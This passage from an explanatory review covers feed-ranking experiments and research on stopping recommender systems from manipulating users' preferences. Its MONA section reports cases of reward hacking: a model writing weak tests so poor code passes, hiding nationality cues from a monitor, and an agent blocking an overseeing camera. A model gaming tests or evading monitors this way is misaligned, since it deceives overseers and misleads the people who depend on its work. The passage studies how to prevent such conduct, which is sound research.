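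Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2024 that the experiment had not compared the chronological feed with Facebook's usual ranked feed, because Meta had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to limit misinformation. If so, the study is still a fair test of switching feeds in those months, but it may understate how much Facebook's usual ranking differs from a chronological feed.

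A more basic limit is that everyone in the experiment had already been using the ranked feed, so the study could only test whether switching it off reverses any changes it had caused. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both switching the ranked feed on and switching it off.

In the summer of 2023, about a quarter of their participants were using X's chronological feed and the rest its ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned everyone to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among those who started on the chronological feed, switching to the ranked feed had these effects:

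| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% |

The switch moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current events (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). It had no detectable effect on which party they supported or on their hostility towards the other party. The changes seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

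Switching the ranked feed off did not reverse the change. People who moved to the chronological feed differed from those who stayed on the ranked one by only 0.02 standard deviations, in the conservative direction. This estimate is precise enough to make a reversal as large as the original change very unlikely.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to whom people follow. The ranked feed introduced users to conservative activists, and some users followed them. Those accounts would also appear in a chronological feed, so turning off the ranking would not remove them. To check this, the researchers examined people's chronological feeds at the end of the study, including what people on the ranked feed would have seen if they had used the chronological one. Among people who had started on the chronological feed, those who had switched to the ranked one had about 60% more posts by conservative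 accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not.

This comparison is somewhat like Google's post-period, because both groups have the same ranking rule and the remaining difference between them comes from their earlier feeds. Following an account is also closer to a content preference than an opinion about Trump is. But users may follow an activist because their tastes have changed or because they have just discovered someone they would always have liked.

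The two groups had also chosen their original feeds themselves. People who chose the chronological feed were slightly older on average, more likely to have been to college, and used X more for news. Adjusting for these differences did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups may have differed in ways nobody measured. The comparison for turning on the ranked feed included only about 1,200 people.

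Even so, this is the best public evidence that a real platform's ranking algorithm can change political opinions more than a chronological feed does. It doesn't show that training on engagement caused the change. Posts in the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed, but the ranked feed also added posts from accounts that people did not follow and showed fewer posts from news organizations. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects also depend on the preferences of the platform's owner.

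A chronological feed can also change the people who read it, so it is not a neutral baseline. To compare how much chronological and algorithmic feeds change people, a study would need a third group that uses neither. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who left Facebook became less polarized, but that experiment did not compare ways of ranking the feed.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compared posts chosen by Twitter's engagement-based algorithm with posts from a chronological feed, and asked readers how they reacted. The algorithm's posts made readers feel worse about the other political side by 0.17 standard deviations and better about their own by 0.08. The political posts it chose expressed 0.75 standard deviations more anger than those in the chronological feed, and readers felt 0.37 standard deviations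 more anger when reading them. These results support the idea that ranking by engagement selects more provocative material, but the study measured reactions to particular posts, and those reactions may pass as quickly as the anger in Piccardi's experiment.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a study of 715 X users, examines which human values the feed amplifies. It does not test whether the feed changes what users value.

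The evidence that ranked feeds change people more than chronological feeds do is mixed: there was an effect on X, but none was found on Meta's platforms. The two results are compatible if ranked feeds mainly affect people when they first use them, but the results may also differ because the platforms, years or participants were different.

### What short experiments on individuals can miss

Null results over a few weeks do not rule out effects over years. In Google's experiments, the learned change grew more slowly as it approached its final size. If half of that change took 30 days, a one-week test would capture about 15% of it and a three-month test about 88%. An effect can also be too small to detect after one session and still build up. If 23 minutes of videos moved someone's opinion by 0.001 on Liu's scale, none of those experiments would detect it, but 300 such sessions would move it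 by 0.3 if the effects added up.

These effects might not add up over time, however. People get used to what they see, and the willingness of Google's users to click settled at a new level instead of continuing to fall. For the same reason, we can't estimate the effect of a year by multiplying Piccardi's one-week effect by 52.

The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, an announcement of Gauthier's study, suggests that opinions about current issues can shift within weeks, while political identities may take much longer. A study that measures only party loyalty could therefore miss a change already under way.

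Most of these experiments also measure attitudes, whereas induced preference shift is a change in which items a person values. Attitudes and content preferences can change independently, so finding no effect on political attitudes is weak evidence about content preferences, and a change in attitudes is weak evidence that a recommender has made someone more likely to click.

Measuring clicks during the experiment doesn't show whether preferences changed, because the groups are choosing from different material. Liu's participants chose more videos from one side when the website offered them more from that side. A final session offering everyone the same videos would have shown whether any of that difference remained.

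Experiments that randomly assign individual users also miss the effects users have on each other. Suppose a hostile feed lowers a user's warmth towards the other party by 1 degree directly, and by another 3 degrees if all her friends have the same feed, because they start to post more angrily. Researchers who give this feed to a random half of users will find that half 1 degree colder than the rest. Both halves have lost 1.5 degrees because of their friends, but this doesn't appear in the comparison. If the platform gave everyone the hostile feed, warmth would fall by 4 degrees.

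Writers and video makers can adapt too. If a platform starts to reward angry headlines, newspapers may write more of them for every reader, including those in the control group. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design held the supply of videos largely fixed, and Hohnhold and colleagues similarly warn that experiments on users do not measure how advertisers and publishers react.

Researchers could reduce this problem by assigning whole communities, such as cities or groups of users who mostly interact with one another, to a feed. They would have far fewer independent units to compare, so they would need large effects or very many communities. But producers who serve the whole country would still respond to the platform as a whole.

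### Whether a real recommender has learned that changing users pays

None of these experiments tests whether a deployed recommender has learned to change its users because this increases engagement, and no public study appears to. In Piccardi's and Liu's experiments, the researchers decided what to promote. Gauthier and colleagues studied X's own ranking, but their results would look the same if X's algorithm only predicted the next click and changed people by accident, or if the company had deliberately favoured certain accounts.

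Google's ads are the closest case. Google's engineers measured how ads changed users, found that the change affected the business, and included this effect in the metric they use to judge new versions of the ad system. A version can therefore score well partly because of how it changes people's later willingness to click. This is a real-world example of selection by long-term results. In Krueger's experiments, such selection was enough to make learners act on an incentive that their own training hid.

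But people at Google discovered the effect through experiments designed to find it, and then decided to reward it. The change they sought was fairly benign, since users became more willing to click on ads because the ads were better. The case shows that changes in users can be measurable and profitable on a real platform, but not that an algorithm found a harmful way to produce them, as the simulated recommender did when it polarized people.

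A test of that would need the company's cooperation, because researchers would have to know how it trains the recommender and chooses which versions to launch. They could then carry out the following experiment:

1. Randomly assign users, for several months, either to the deployed recommender or to a version trained on the same data that gets credit only for the next response.
2. Show both groups the same randomly chosen slates for a few weeks. Different choices would show that the two systems had affected users differently, and more engagement in the deployed system's group would suggest that its effect on users pays.
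3. Retrain the deployed recommender in a simulation where users respond as they do in the logs but recommendations cannot change their tastes, and compare what it recommends.

If the system stopped making the recommendations that had changed users profitably in a simulation where users' tastes stay fixed, that would be good evidence that it had been making them for that reason. The weak point is the simulation, which needs an accurate model of how real tastes change to remove that change and leave everything else the same.

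Researchers could also look directly for recommendations that reduce engagement now but increase it later. In the simulated user-tampering experiment, the system showed left-wing users a run of right-wing posts that they seldom clicked. A real system might similarly keep showing people items with a low predicted response, after which their tastes shift and their engagement rises. Some of the same pattern would appear if the system were exploring or trying to introduce people to content they already had a taste for, so researchers would still need the identical slates to find out whether tastes had changed.

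Companies may already hold some of the long-term data. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* explains that Facebook keeps a holdout group of users who do not receive the changes it is testing, so that it can measure the combined effect of those changes over time. Economists used this existing group as a nine-year experiment on advertising. A similar group that kept a myopic recommender for years would give researchers the comparison they need, if the company also let them show both groups the same slates at the end.

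## Removing the incentive to change users

A recommender has an incentive to manipulate its users only if doing so increases its reward. One way to protect people is to keep rewarding clicks or viewing time but change the training so that the system isn't rewarded for changing what they want. Designers then don't have to decide which preferences people should have. Krueger and colleagues argue that this approach can discourage every strategy that relies on manipulating preferences, even if nobody knows what those strategies are.

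Having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. Suppose Ruth goes to a council meeting with a friend and comes home interested in local politics. If her app loses reward whenever her tastes change, it has an incentive to keep council clips from her. If it neither gains nor loses reward, it can show her what she now likes. Krueger and colleagues think having no incentive either way is often better, because people also change their preferences for good reasons, such as a sound argument or new evidence. Even without an incentive, the app may still change Ruth's tastes by accident.

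*Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) explains that a recommender has an incentive to change users' opinions only if its content affects those opinions and the opinions affect its reward. A recommender can hardly avoid affecting opinions, so the remedies mostly target the effect of opinions on reward.

### Myopic training

The simplest remedy is to set the discount factor to zero, so that the system gets no credit for making Ruth easier to please next month. This requires no model of her preferences. But it also rules out harmless planning, such as starting her on a series that already suits her taste when a short clip would bring more viewing today.

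Setting each learner's discount factor to zero may also not be enough to make the system myopic, because an outer loop can still select learners for their later performance. Krueger and colleagues warn that engineers often hide the incentive to change users by rule of thumb, for example by training offline on past data. If they don't know that this protects users, someone may later remove the protection by adding an outer loop to tune the learning rate, even without changing the reward.

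A truly myopic recommender still changes people's preferences, though in Carroll's simulations it changed them much less than a long-horizon one did. The remaining drift comes from how people react to accurate recommendations, so shortening the horizon further can't remove it.

### Swapping learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping to deal with the incentives that an outer loop reveals. Several learners train in parallel on separate copies of the environment:

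1. Each learner starts in its own copy, where it makes an observation, acts and receives a reward.
2. All the learners then move to different copies in a fixed rotation, leaving behind whatever changes they made.
3. After a set number of steps, the outer loop scores the learners and replaces the worst with copies of the best.

If there are more learners than steps between scorings, no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop acts. In the prisoner's dilemma test, cooperating lowers a learner's current reward by half a point and raises the next reward in that copy by a full point. Swapping gives that full point to another learner instead of the one that cooperated, so cooperating lowers a learner's score relative to the others, and the outer loop selects against it.

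With swapping, the results on both unit tests were close to those of learners with no outer loop. The exceptions were small populations scored very often. When ten learners were scored at every step, agents still cooperated as much as 20% of the time. Swapping also stopped the Q-learner from settling on cooperation in any run, presumably because an agent's own last move no longer determined the state it faced.

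Swapping failed in the toy news recommender. All the copies began with the same users, but each copy's users then changed in response to what they saw, so the best article for one type of user in one copy might be a poor choice in another. Krueger and colleagues found that swapping mainly slowed learning when there was no outer loop, and did not noticeably reduce the shift when there was one. A company that rotated recommenders among groups of cities would probably have the same trouble, since those audiences differ from the start.

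Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) point out in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that rotating learners between copies weakens the incentive without removing it, because the learners eventually return to copies they have already influenced.

### Delicate state and the cut in the graph

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt divide the world into delicate state and robust state. Delicate state is anything that is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. Everything else is robust state, such as the bandwidth a video service uses, which has a known price.

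A reward can be hard to write because people may disagree about which beliefs are better, or may think it wrong for a company to rank beliefs. Designers may also distrust their own ranking. Sometimes the law forbids the reward, as it might if a trading program were rewarded for moving the price of an asset.

The method also requires the delicate state to be stable, meaning that an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt compare a stable state to a puzzle box that opens easily when pressed in the right places but survives fumbling, or even being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and many influences pull them in different directions.

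A path-specific objective counts only the effects on reward that do not pass through the delicate state. To construct one, the designers take the system's causal influence diagram and delete the arrows into the delicate state from the recommendation and from the robust state. They have to delete both because a recommendation can also affect the delicate state indirectly. For instance, it might make Ruth visit more often, and frequent visits might change her opinions. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the system can still consider her opinions when it chooses what to show.

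The deletion happens only in the model that scores the system's actions. In the world, a council clip can still affect Ruth. The scoring replaces her later opinions with their natural value, the value they would have had if the system had taken some default action:

score of action a = expected total reward after a, with later opinions as they would be after the default action

In the earlier example, Ruth's app shows her either a council clip or a bread lesson tonight, and a council clip tomorrow. Her chance of clicking tonight is 30% if the app shows the clip and 50% if it shows the lesson. Her chance of clicking tomorrow is 60% if she was shown the clip tonight and 30% if she was shown the lesson. An app that maximizes her expected clicks over both evenings therefore shows the clip tonight, because the expected total is 0.9 clicks with the clip and 0.8 with the lesson.

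If the default action is the lesson, the path-specific objective uses tomorrow's 30% for both options, so the clip scores 0.6 and the lesson 0.8. If the default is the clip, it uses 60% for both, and the scores are 0.9 and 1.1. The app shows the lesson either way, because the options then differ only in tonight's click. In longer problems, the default can affect the choice. For example, getting Ruth to subscribe to a politics channel raises the score only if her natural opinions include an interest in politics.

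Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to fill in the natural value:

| Method | Later delicate state used in the scoring | What designers need |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become under a trusted default policy | A good simulation of the whole system |
| State baseline | What a rule for its usual development predicts | Knowledge of how it tends to change |
| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | A record of that value, and little expected change |

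The paper describes the policy baseline as the most principled method and the other two methods as heuristics. Whichever method designers choose, the natural value must not depend, even indirectly, on the action being scored, or the incentive to change users returns.

### The person on the path

A small example shows how the objective changes an agent's behaviour. The agent tries to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has melted by the time the agent arrives. The short route earns 10, but a person is blocking it. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns no reward but clears the path.

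A standard agent barges and then takes the short way, for a total of 10. The path-specific agent treats the person's position as delicate and uses the fixed-state method. It scores every plan as though the person will stay on the path. Barging and then taking the short way therefore scores 0, so the agent takes the long way and gets 1.

An engineer could also stop the standard agent by adding a penalty of 11 for barging, which would reduce the value of its plan to −1. This penalty is easy to write because everyone can say what is wrong with pushing people into rivers. It would be much harder to write one for every bad change in someone's political beliefs.

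The path-specific agent still responds to where the person is. In a variant where it takes a random action 10% of the time, it sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short route, which the person no longer blocks, and its average reward rises to 1.43. With the penalty included, the average is 0.9.

A recommender trained in this way would not steer Ruth towards politics to get clicks later. If she became interested in politics for any reason, including an accidental effect of its own recommendations, it would show her more political content. This flexibility depends on taking the fixed value from the present state at each decision. If the designers kept the person's starting position fixed throughout, the agent would take the long way even when the path was clear.

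### Frozen preference models

Everitt and colleagues proposed computing the reward from the clicks predicted by a stored model of the user, instead of from the user's real clicks. The system then gains nothing from changing the user's opinions, because the stored model does not change when they do. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that this method amounts to a path-specific objective with a fixed state.

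Whether this approach works depends on how the model is trained. Everitt and colleagues require the model to predict whether a user would click if earlier posts had not changed her opinions. They suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the app offered that post on its own.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) explains how a more ordinary click model can bring the problem back. Companies commonly fit such models to past behaviour, which reflects how recommendations affected people. Suppose that, in the logs, people who saw an alarming post in the morning clicked on more posts like it in the evening. A model that takes the morning's posts as an input will learn this pattern. A system that plans using the model can then increase predicted clicks by showing the alarming post in the morning.

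Both versions of the design can have the same causal influence diagram, so the diagram alone can't show which is safe. *Discovering Agents* concludes that such analysis is reliable only if the rules governing the variables outside the agent's control do not depend on one another. Here they do, because the way the model predicts clicks depends on how real people reacted to recommendations.

Kasirzadeh and Evans objected that updating the model creates a further difficulty. Engineers could refresh it regularly from recent clicks, much as the barging agent checks where the person is before each decision. The refreshed model would include tastes that the recommender had changed by accident, along with those that changed for other reasons. This gives the recommender no incentive to change tastes as long as it treats the model as fixed in each decision. But the incentive could return if an outer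 loop selected recommenders by their real clicks over several refreshes.

### A retest in the toy news recommender

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested path-specific objectives in the news simulation where context swapping had failed. Each run lasted 2,000 steps, and they repeated the experiment with 100 random seeds.

They treated users' interests as delicate and their loyalty as robust, reasoning that a service may build loyalty by being good but should not try to change what people like. They applied the new objective to the scores that the outer loop used to compare recommenders:

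- The fixed-state version scored each recommender as if users still had their initial interests.
- The policy baseline simulated how interests would have developed under random recommendations.
- The state baseline assumed that each type of user came to like its favourite topic slightly more at every step.

All three versions reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline reducing it slightly more than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, and training took less than 15% longer. Context swapping reduced drift at first, because it slowed learning. It later made the recommenders more accurate, and by the end they had caused more drift than recommenders without it.

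This is good evidence that the outer loop's incentive caused part of the drift, and that designers can easily remove that part. But drift continued under every method, and even random recommendations caused some. In this simulation, people always become more interested in whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics.

The path-specific recommenders changed the mix of users about as fast as the ordinary one. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt intended this, but it means that a recommender could still improve its score by attracting predictable users and losing the others. To prevent that, designers would have to treat loyalty as delicate too.

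### What experiments cannot identify

Applying the method to real people is harder. Except for effects one step ahead, experiments alone cannot identify the effect that a path-specific objective needs. To measure it directly, researchers would have to show Ruth the council clip but have her opinions develop as though she had seen the bread lesson instead. They can observe what happens after the clip or after the lesson, but not this combination. The calculation for her two evenings was possible only because the example specifies how her clicks depend on her opinions.

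A programmer can produce the mixture in a simulation by setting the simulated user's opinions by hand, but the result is only as good as the model of the user. Designers have to build that model from clicks, which are consistent with more than one set of preferences. They also have to decide which variables belong in the graph and which are delicate, and the choice of delicate variables is partly a moral one.

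Stability is also hard to establish. One harmful example can show that a state is unstable, but Farquhar, Carey and Everitt say that proving stability is an empirical matter and a question of degree. They describe a user whose existing beliefs make him most interested in content that will radicalize him. A system that aims only to interest him will radicalize him, whether or not it would gain from doing so.

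According to Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* raised a general form of this objection. If a person's opinions carry information about the system's reward, the system may systematically influence those opinions even if it has no incentive to. The experiments on real feeds can't establish how common this is. Gauthier and colleagues measured a conservative shift in political opinions on X. If X's algorithm had no incentive to cause that shift, the result would suggest that political opinions are somewhat unstable, but the algorithm's incentives are not public.

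### Myopic training with an overseer's approval

In later work at Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to keep the protection of myopia while still allowing some planning. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), they train an agent at each step on the sum of the immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is an estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent gets no credit for later rewards, so it learns a long-term plan only if the overseer can see in advance why each step is useful.

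MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesirable strategy that needs at least two steps to work. The three-phase strategy that polarized simulated users is an example. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards. It still has one on the present approval, so it may learn to make an action look better to the overseer than it is.

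They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, none of them a recommender:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but very simple tests, so poor code could pass. MONA earned less measured reward but produced code that did better on separate, high-quality tests.
- A language model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, and then approved or rejected them from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. The ordinary agent learned to hide clues to nationality in its wording, past a monitor meant to catch them. The MONA agent did about as well as possible without using nationality.
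- An agent on a grid had to push one box into a hole, watched by a camera that ended the task. With a longer horizon, it learned to block the camera and push in a second box. The MONA agent pushed in one.

The overseer did not have to recognize the bad strategies for this to work, but the source of the approval mattered a great deal. In one version of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model completed each decision, and the outcome served as approval. The agent then learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the frozen model acted on it. Similarly, a recommender's overseer would have to judge a recommendation without seeing what the user clicked on afterwards. If approval rose with Ruth's later clicks, the recommender would again have an incentive to change her tastes.

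Farquhar, Varma and colleagues describe Everitt's frozen preference model as a special case of MONA with no real reward. Unlike a path-specific objective, MONA does not require designers to separate delicate from robust state or simulate how opinions develop. It also lets an overseer who foresees harmful drift withhold approval, which myopic training alone does not. But someone would have to judge an enormous number of recommendations well, and MONA does not address single-step hacks, so a misleading headline that earns an immediate click would still be rewarded. The method can also rule out excellent strategies that the overseer does not understand, which is partly why its designers did not recommend it for the systems of 2025.

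Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced MONA's perfect overseer with classifiers trained to distinguish intended behaviour from cheating. In the original paper's data for neural-network agents on the camera task, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5% of the time and the MONA agent never did. With the learned overseer, the agent in the best run also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under the perfect overseer.

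These were small pilot runs, mostly with one random seed each and at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The result does not show that learned approval is safe, because an agent that has barely learned to do anything has little chance to cheat. Heath proposes recommenders as one of the next places to try the method, and expects the main difficulty there to be getting an approval signal that captures what users value rather than how much they engage.

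## Penalizing the change itself

Carroll and colleagues propose measuring how much a recommender changes its users, whether or not it gains from the change, and penalizing it accordingly. In *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021), an early short version of their paper, they say they would rather build a capable long-horizon system that avoids undesirable shifts than limit the system by making it myopic.

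Under one proposal, before a company deploys a new recommendation policy, it estimates how the policy would change users' preferences, checks whether those changes look suspicious, and trains the policy to avoid the ones that do.

### Predicting shifts before deployment

An app's logs contain slates and choices but no preferences, so Carroll and colleagues train a neural network to infer preferences from the logs. The network produces a belief about a user's next preferences, meaning a probability for each preference vector she might have. Their choice model turns this belief and the next slate into a probability for each item. Training adjusts the network until the items people picked get high probability, so the network learns whatever preferences best explain the choices.

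The trained network can then stand in for real users. To predict how a new policy would change Ruth's tastes over the next month, the company would

1. feed the network her past slates and choices, to get a belief about her preferences now,
2. generate a slate with the new policy,
3. draw an imagined choice from the predicted probabilities, and
4. add the slate and the choice to her history and repeat.

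Many simulated months give a range of possible outcomes without exposing real users to the new policy. But the network has to handle histories that the old policy never produced. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs, which usually come from many different policies, would be varied enough for this.

Older versions of the app may already have changed Ruth's preferences, and predicting forward from today can't show by how much. A second network therefore uses her later choices to infer the preferences she had when she joined. A third predicts how those preferences would have developed under another policy. The third network did somewhat worse than the others in tests, but the penalty depends on it, because training compares each simulated user's preferences with those she would have had under a safer policy.

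### Safe and natural shifts

Carroll and colleagues name a few preference changes they are willing to trust, which they call safe shifts, and treat large departures from them as a warning. They do not try to define a good preference change.

The simplest option is to count only no change as safe, so the company compares Ruth's preferences with those she had at the start. They call this very crude, because people's tastes also change for ordinary reasons.

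The other is the natural preference shift. Ideally, this is how Ruth's tastes would develop if she could take in the whole catalogue and had full control over how they changed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so Carroll and colleagues approximate the shift with random recommendations. With random slates, the policy no longer chooses the content, but Ruth still sees only three videos out of millions.

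### How the distance works

To compare a user's actual preferences, u, with those she would have had after a safe shift, Carroll and colleagues use the item x that she picks at each step:

distance = u·x − u(safe)·x

The measure is the sum of the expected distances over all steps. The idea is that a policy is safe if the items people pick under it would have suited them just as well had their tastes changed safely.

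Suppose the two features are politics and baking, and a user's preferences move from (1, 0), all politics, to (0, 1), all baking. The safe shift is no change. If she picks a pure baking lesson, (0, 1), it is worth 1 to her now and would have been worth 0 before, so the distance is 1. If she picks a documentary about the politics of bread prices, (0.7, 0.7), it is worth 0.7 under both sets of preferences, so the distance is 0 even though her tastes have changed completely.

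The distance can be negative. If the slate holds only politics clips, she has to pick (1, 0), which gives a distance of −1 and cancels out the distance from a baking lesson the day before. The straight-line distance between her old and new preferences is about 1.41 whatever she picks.

Carroll and colleagues say that other measures could easily replace theirs. Their measure has the advantage of ignoring preference changes that don't affect how much a user values what she watches. But a recommender can keep the measure small either by preventing a change or by choosing items that hide it.

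### The penalized objective

The recommender's objective is engagement minus a penalty for each distance. Engagement here means u·x, the value to the user of the item she picks, and not clicks or viewing time. If ν₁ is the weight on the distance from initial preferences, u₀, and ν₂ the weight on the distance from natural preferences, uₙ, the objective at each step is

u·x − ν₁(u·x − u₀·x) − ν₂(u·x − uₙ·x)

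which is the same as

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) u·x + ν₁ u₀·x + ν₂ uₙ·x

Carroll and colleagues tested the version with both weights at 1/3, which counts current, initial and natural preferences equally. In effect, each item has to suit the user as she is, as she was, and as she would have become under random recommendations. (The pseudocode in their appendix adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which looks like a misprint.)

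Suppose the politics fan would have stayed a politics fan under random recommendations. If we leave out the common factor of 1/3, a recommender that keeps her preferences the same and shows her politics clips gets 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 at each step. One that converts her to baking and then shows her baking lessons gets 1 + 0 + 0 = 1. Both would get 1 on engagement alone, so the penalty creates a strong incentive not to convert her.

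The result is less clear if random recommendations would also have led her to baking. Letting her change and showing her baking lessons scores 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, and keeping her on politics also scores 2, from 1 + 1 + 0. The score therefore favors neither allowing a natural change nor blocking it. The documentary about bread prices scores higher than both, at 2.1.

Unlike a path-specific objective, this penalty can reward the system for holding tastes in place. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively keeps preferences static, which optimizing for initial preferences alone would produce. They describe the combined score as a hedge among several imperfect definitions of value.

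### A simulation with built-in attractors

Because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly, Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users. The simulation represents each user's preferences and each item as directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 if they match and −1 if they are opposite. The users' preferences start at around 130°, with a standard deviation of 20°.

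The rule for how preferences change comes from an economic theory in which people partly choose them. A user expects future slates to resemble the most common items in the current one, and tends to adopt preferences that would make those slates more rewarding. She also gives weight to her existing preferences.

In Carroll and colleagues' environment, users choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80°, and much more consistently near 270°. Users who choose consistently get more value from a slate, so both directions attract them, and a long-horizon recommender gains most by moving them to 270°. This builds Russell's claim about predictable users into the environment. An item at 270° is worth 1 to a user whose tastes have moved there, but −0.77 by her earlier tastes at 130°.

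The network learned from 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, with another 2,500 held back for testing. It predicted preferences nearly as well as an exact calculation using the true rules. The recommenders could choose among six kinds of slate, and trained with a discount factor of 0 (myopic) or 0.99 (long-horizon).

Carroll and colleagues first trained the recommenders directly on the simulated users and scored them with full knowledge of how tastes change:

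| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial preferences | Value by natural preferences | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Under random recommendations, users drifted mostly towards one attractor. Both unpenalized recommenders pushed them towards the other, and the long-horizon one pushed more strongly. The penalty cut the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30% but raised its combined score from 6.33 to 16.05. It also kept users' preferences much closer to the safe shifts.

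The penalized myopic recommender did better than the ordinary myopic one on every measure, including engagement. This was partly luck, because a myopic system doesn't account for how today's slate affects later scores. Carroll and colleagues call its behaviour somewhat arbitrary.

### Replacing the users with a learned model

A company would not know the true rules, so Carroll and colleagues repeated the test with the learned network in place of the simulated users. They used it both to train long-horizon recommenders and to score them:

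| Recommender | True engagement | Estimated engagement | True combined score | Estimated combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalized, trained on users | 7.49 | 5.58 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Penalized, trained on users | 5.28 | 5.42 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Unpenalized, trained on the model | 6.40 | 6.49 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalized, trained on the model | 5.48 | 5.78 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalized recommender trained only on the model had a true score of 15.52, almost as high as the one trained on the users themselves. This is the paper's most encouraging result, because it suggests that a company could train such a policy without experimenting on people.

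The learned model was less reliable for scoring recommenders. It scored the unpenalized recommender trained on users at 8.91, when the true score was 6.33, and the unpenalized one trained on the model at more than twice its true score. Much of the error came from estimating natural preferences. Measured by those preferences, the items picked under the unpenalized recommender trained on users had a true value of −1.09, but the model estimated 2.05. The model also slightly underestimated the scores of the penalized recommenders, so it understated the benefit of the penalty by more than a third.

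It also underestimated how much the penalty reduced engagement. For the recommenders trained on users, it estimated a drop from 5.58 to 5.42, or about 3%, when the real drop was about 30%.

The estimates ranked every penalized recommender above every unpenalized one but reversed the order of the two penalized ones, although Carroll and colleagues stress that the estimates kept the recommenders in the right order. The recommender trained on the model scored higher than the other penalized one by the model's estimate, when it was actually worse. The difference is small, and a policy trained on a model has an obvious advantage when the same model scores it. Still, a company choosing between two similar policies could easily pick the wrong one.

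### How much the result shows

Carroll and colleagues trained the penalized recommenders to maximize the same combined score they used to evaluate them. The rise to 16.05 shows that the training worked, but it is weak evidence that users would be better off. The plots of users' preferences give some further support, since the worst shift disappeared, but calling that shift the worst relies on the same idea of what is safe as the score does. The standard errors, all below 0.1, measure variation among 1,000 simulated histories, not differences between training runs.

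A 30% loss of engagement would be large for a company that depends on people's attention, though Carroll and colleagues call it slight. A loss in u·x need not mean an equal loss in viewing time. The loss would also be smaller for a company that already used a myopic recommender, which would go from 5.71 to 5.28, a drop of less than 8%.

Random recommendations are a doubtful stand-in for natural change. They altered tastes in Jiang's simulation, and in this one they let users drift towards an attractor that the designers had built in. On a real platform, random slates would reflect the catalogue, which will be full of what the old recommender rewarded if creators have spent years making it. Few people would keep using an app that recommended at random, so the company would also have few long histories to learn from. The simulated dataset avoids this problem because half of it came from a policy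 that showed an even mix of content 80% of the time.

The penalty also applies to harmless changes. Suppose the app introduces the politics fan to baking and she loves it, but random recommendations would have left her a politics fan. A baking lesson now scores 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 because it matches only her present tastes. A politics clip that she no longer values scores 0 + 1 + 1 = 2 because it matches both her former tastes and those she would have had under random recommendations.

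In the simulation, users must pick something from every slate, so a recommender could keep showing her political content without losing her. Carroll and colleagues say that adding an option to pick nothing would make this more realistic. They accept that their method is conservative, since no list of safe shifts will be complete. They would rather penalize some safe policies than trust shifts nobody has examined. A company could put less weight on the penalties, but that would also weaken the protection against harmful changes.

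The method also needs a choice model, which may be wrong. When the model was moderately wrong, the network's preference predictions stayed close to those of the exact calculation, but larger errors made the results worse. This problem is easier in the simulation than it would be in practice because all the preference vectors have length 1, so a more careful chooser can't look like someone with a stronger preference. Carroll and colleagues considered dropping the choice model and defining the penalty on behaviour alone, but then the method would no longer separate what people want from what they click.

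Finally, Carroll and colleagues chose an environment that rewards manipulation, and they say that not all real settings will. The choice was reasonable because a penalty on manipulation is hard to test where nothing rewards it. But their results don't measure how much a real recommender gains by changing its users, or how much it would lose if it stopped. Carroll and colleagues also expect real people's tastes to depend on beliefs about the world, not just on what people expect to see in their feeds. Learning those effects might take a much larger and more varied dataset.

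### Work since 2022

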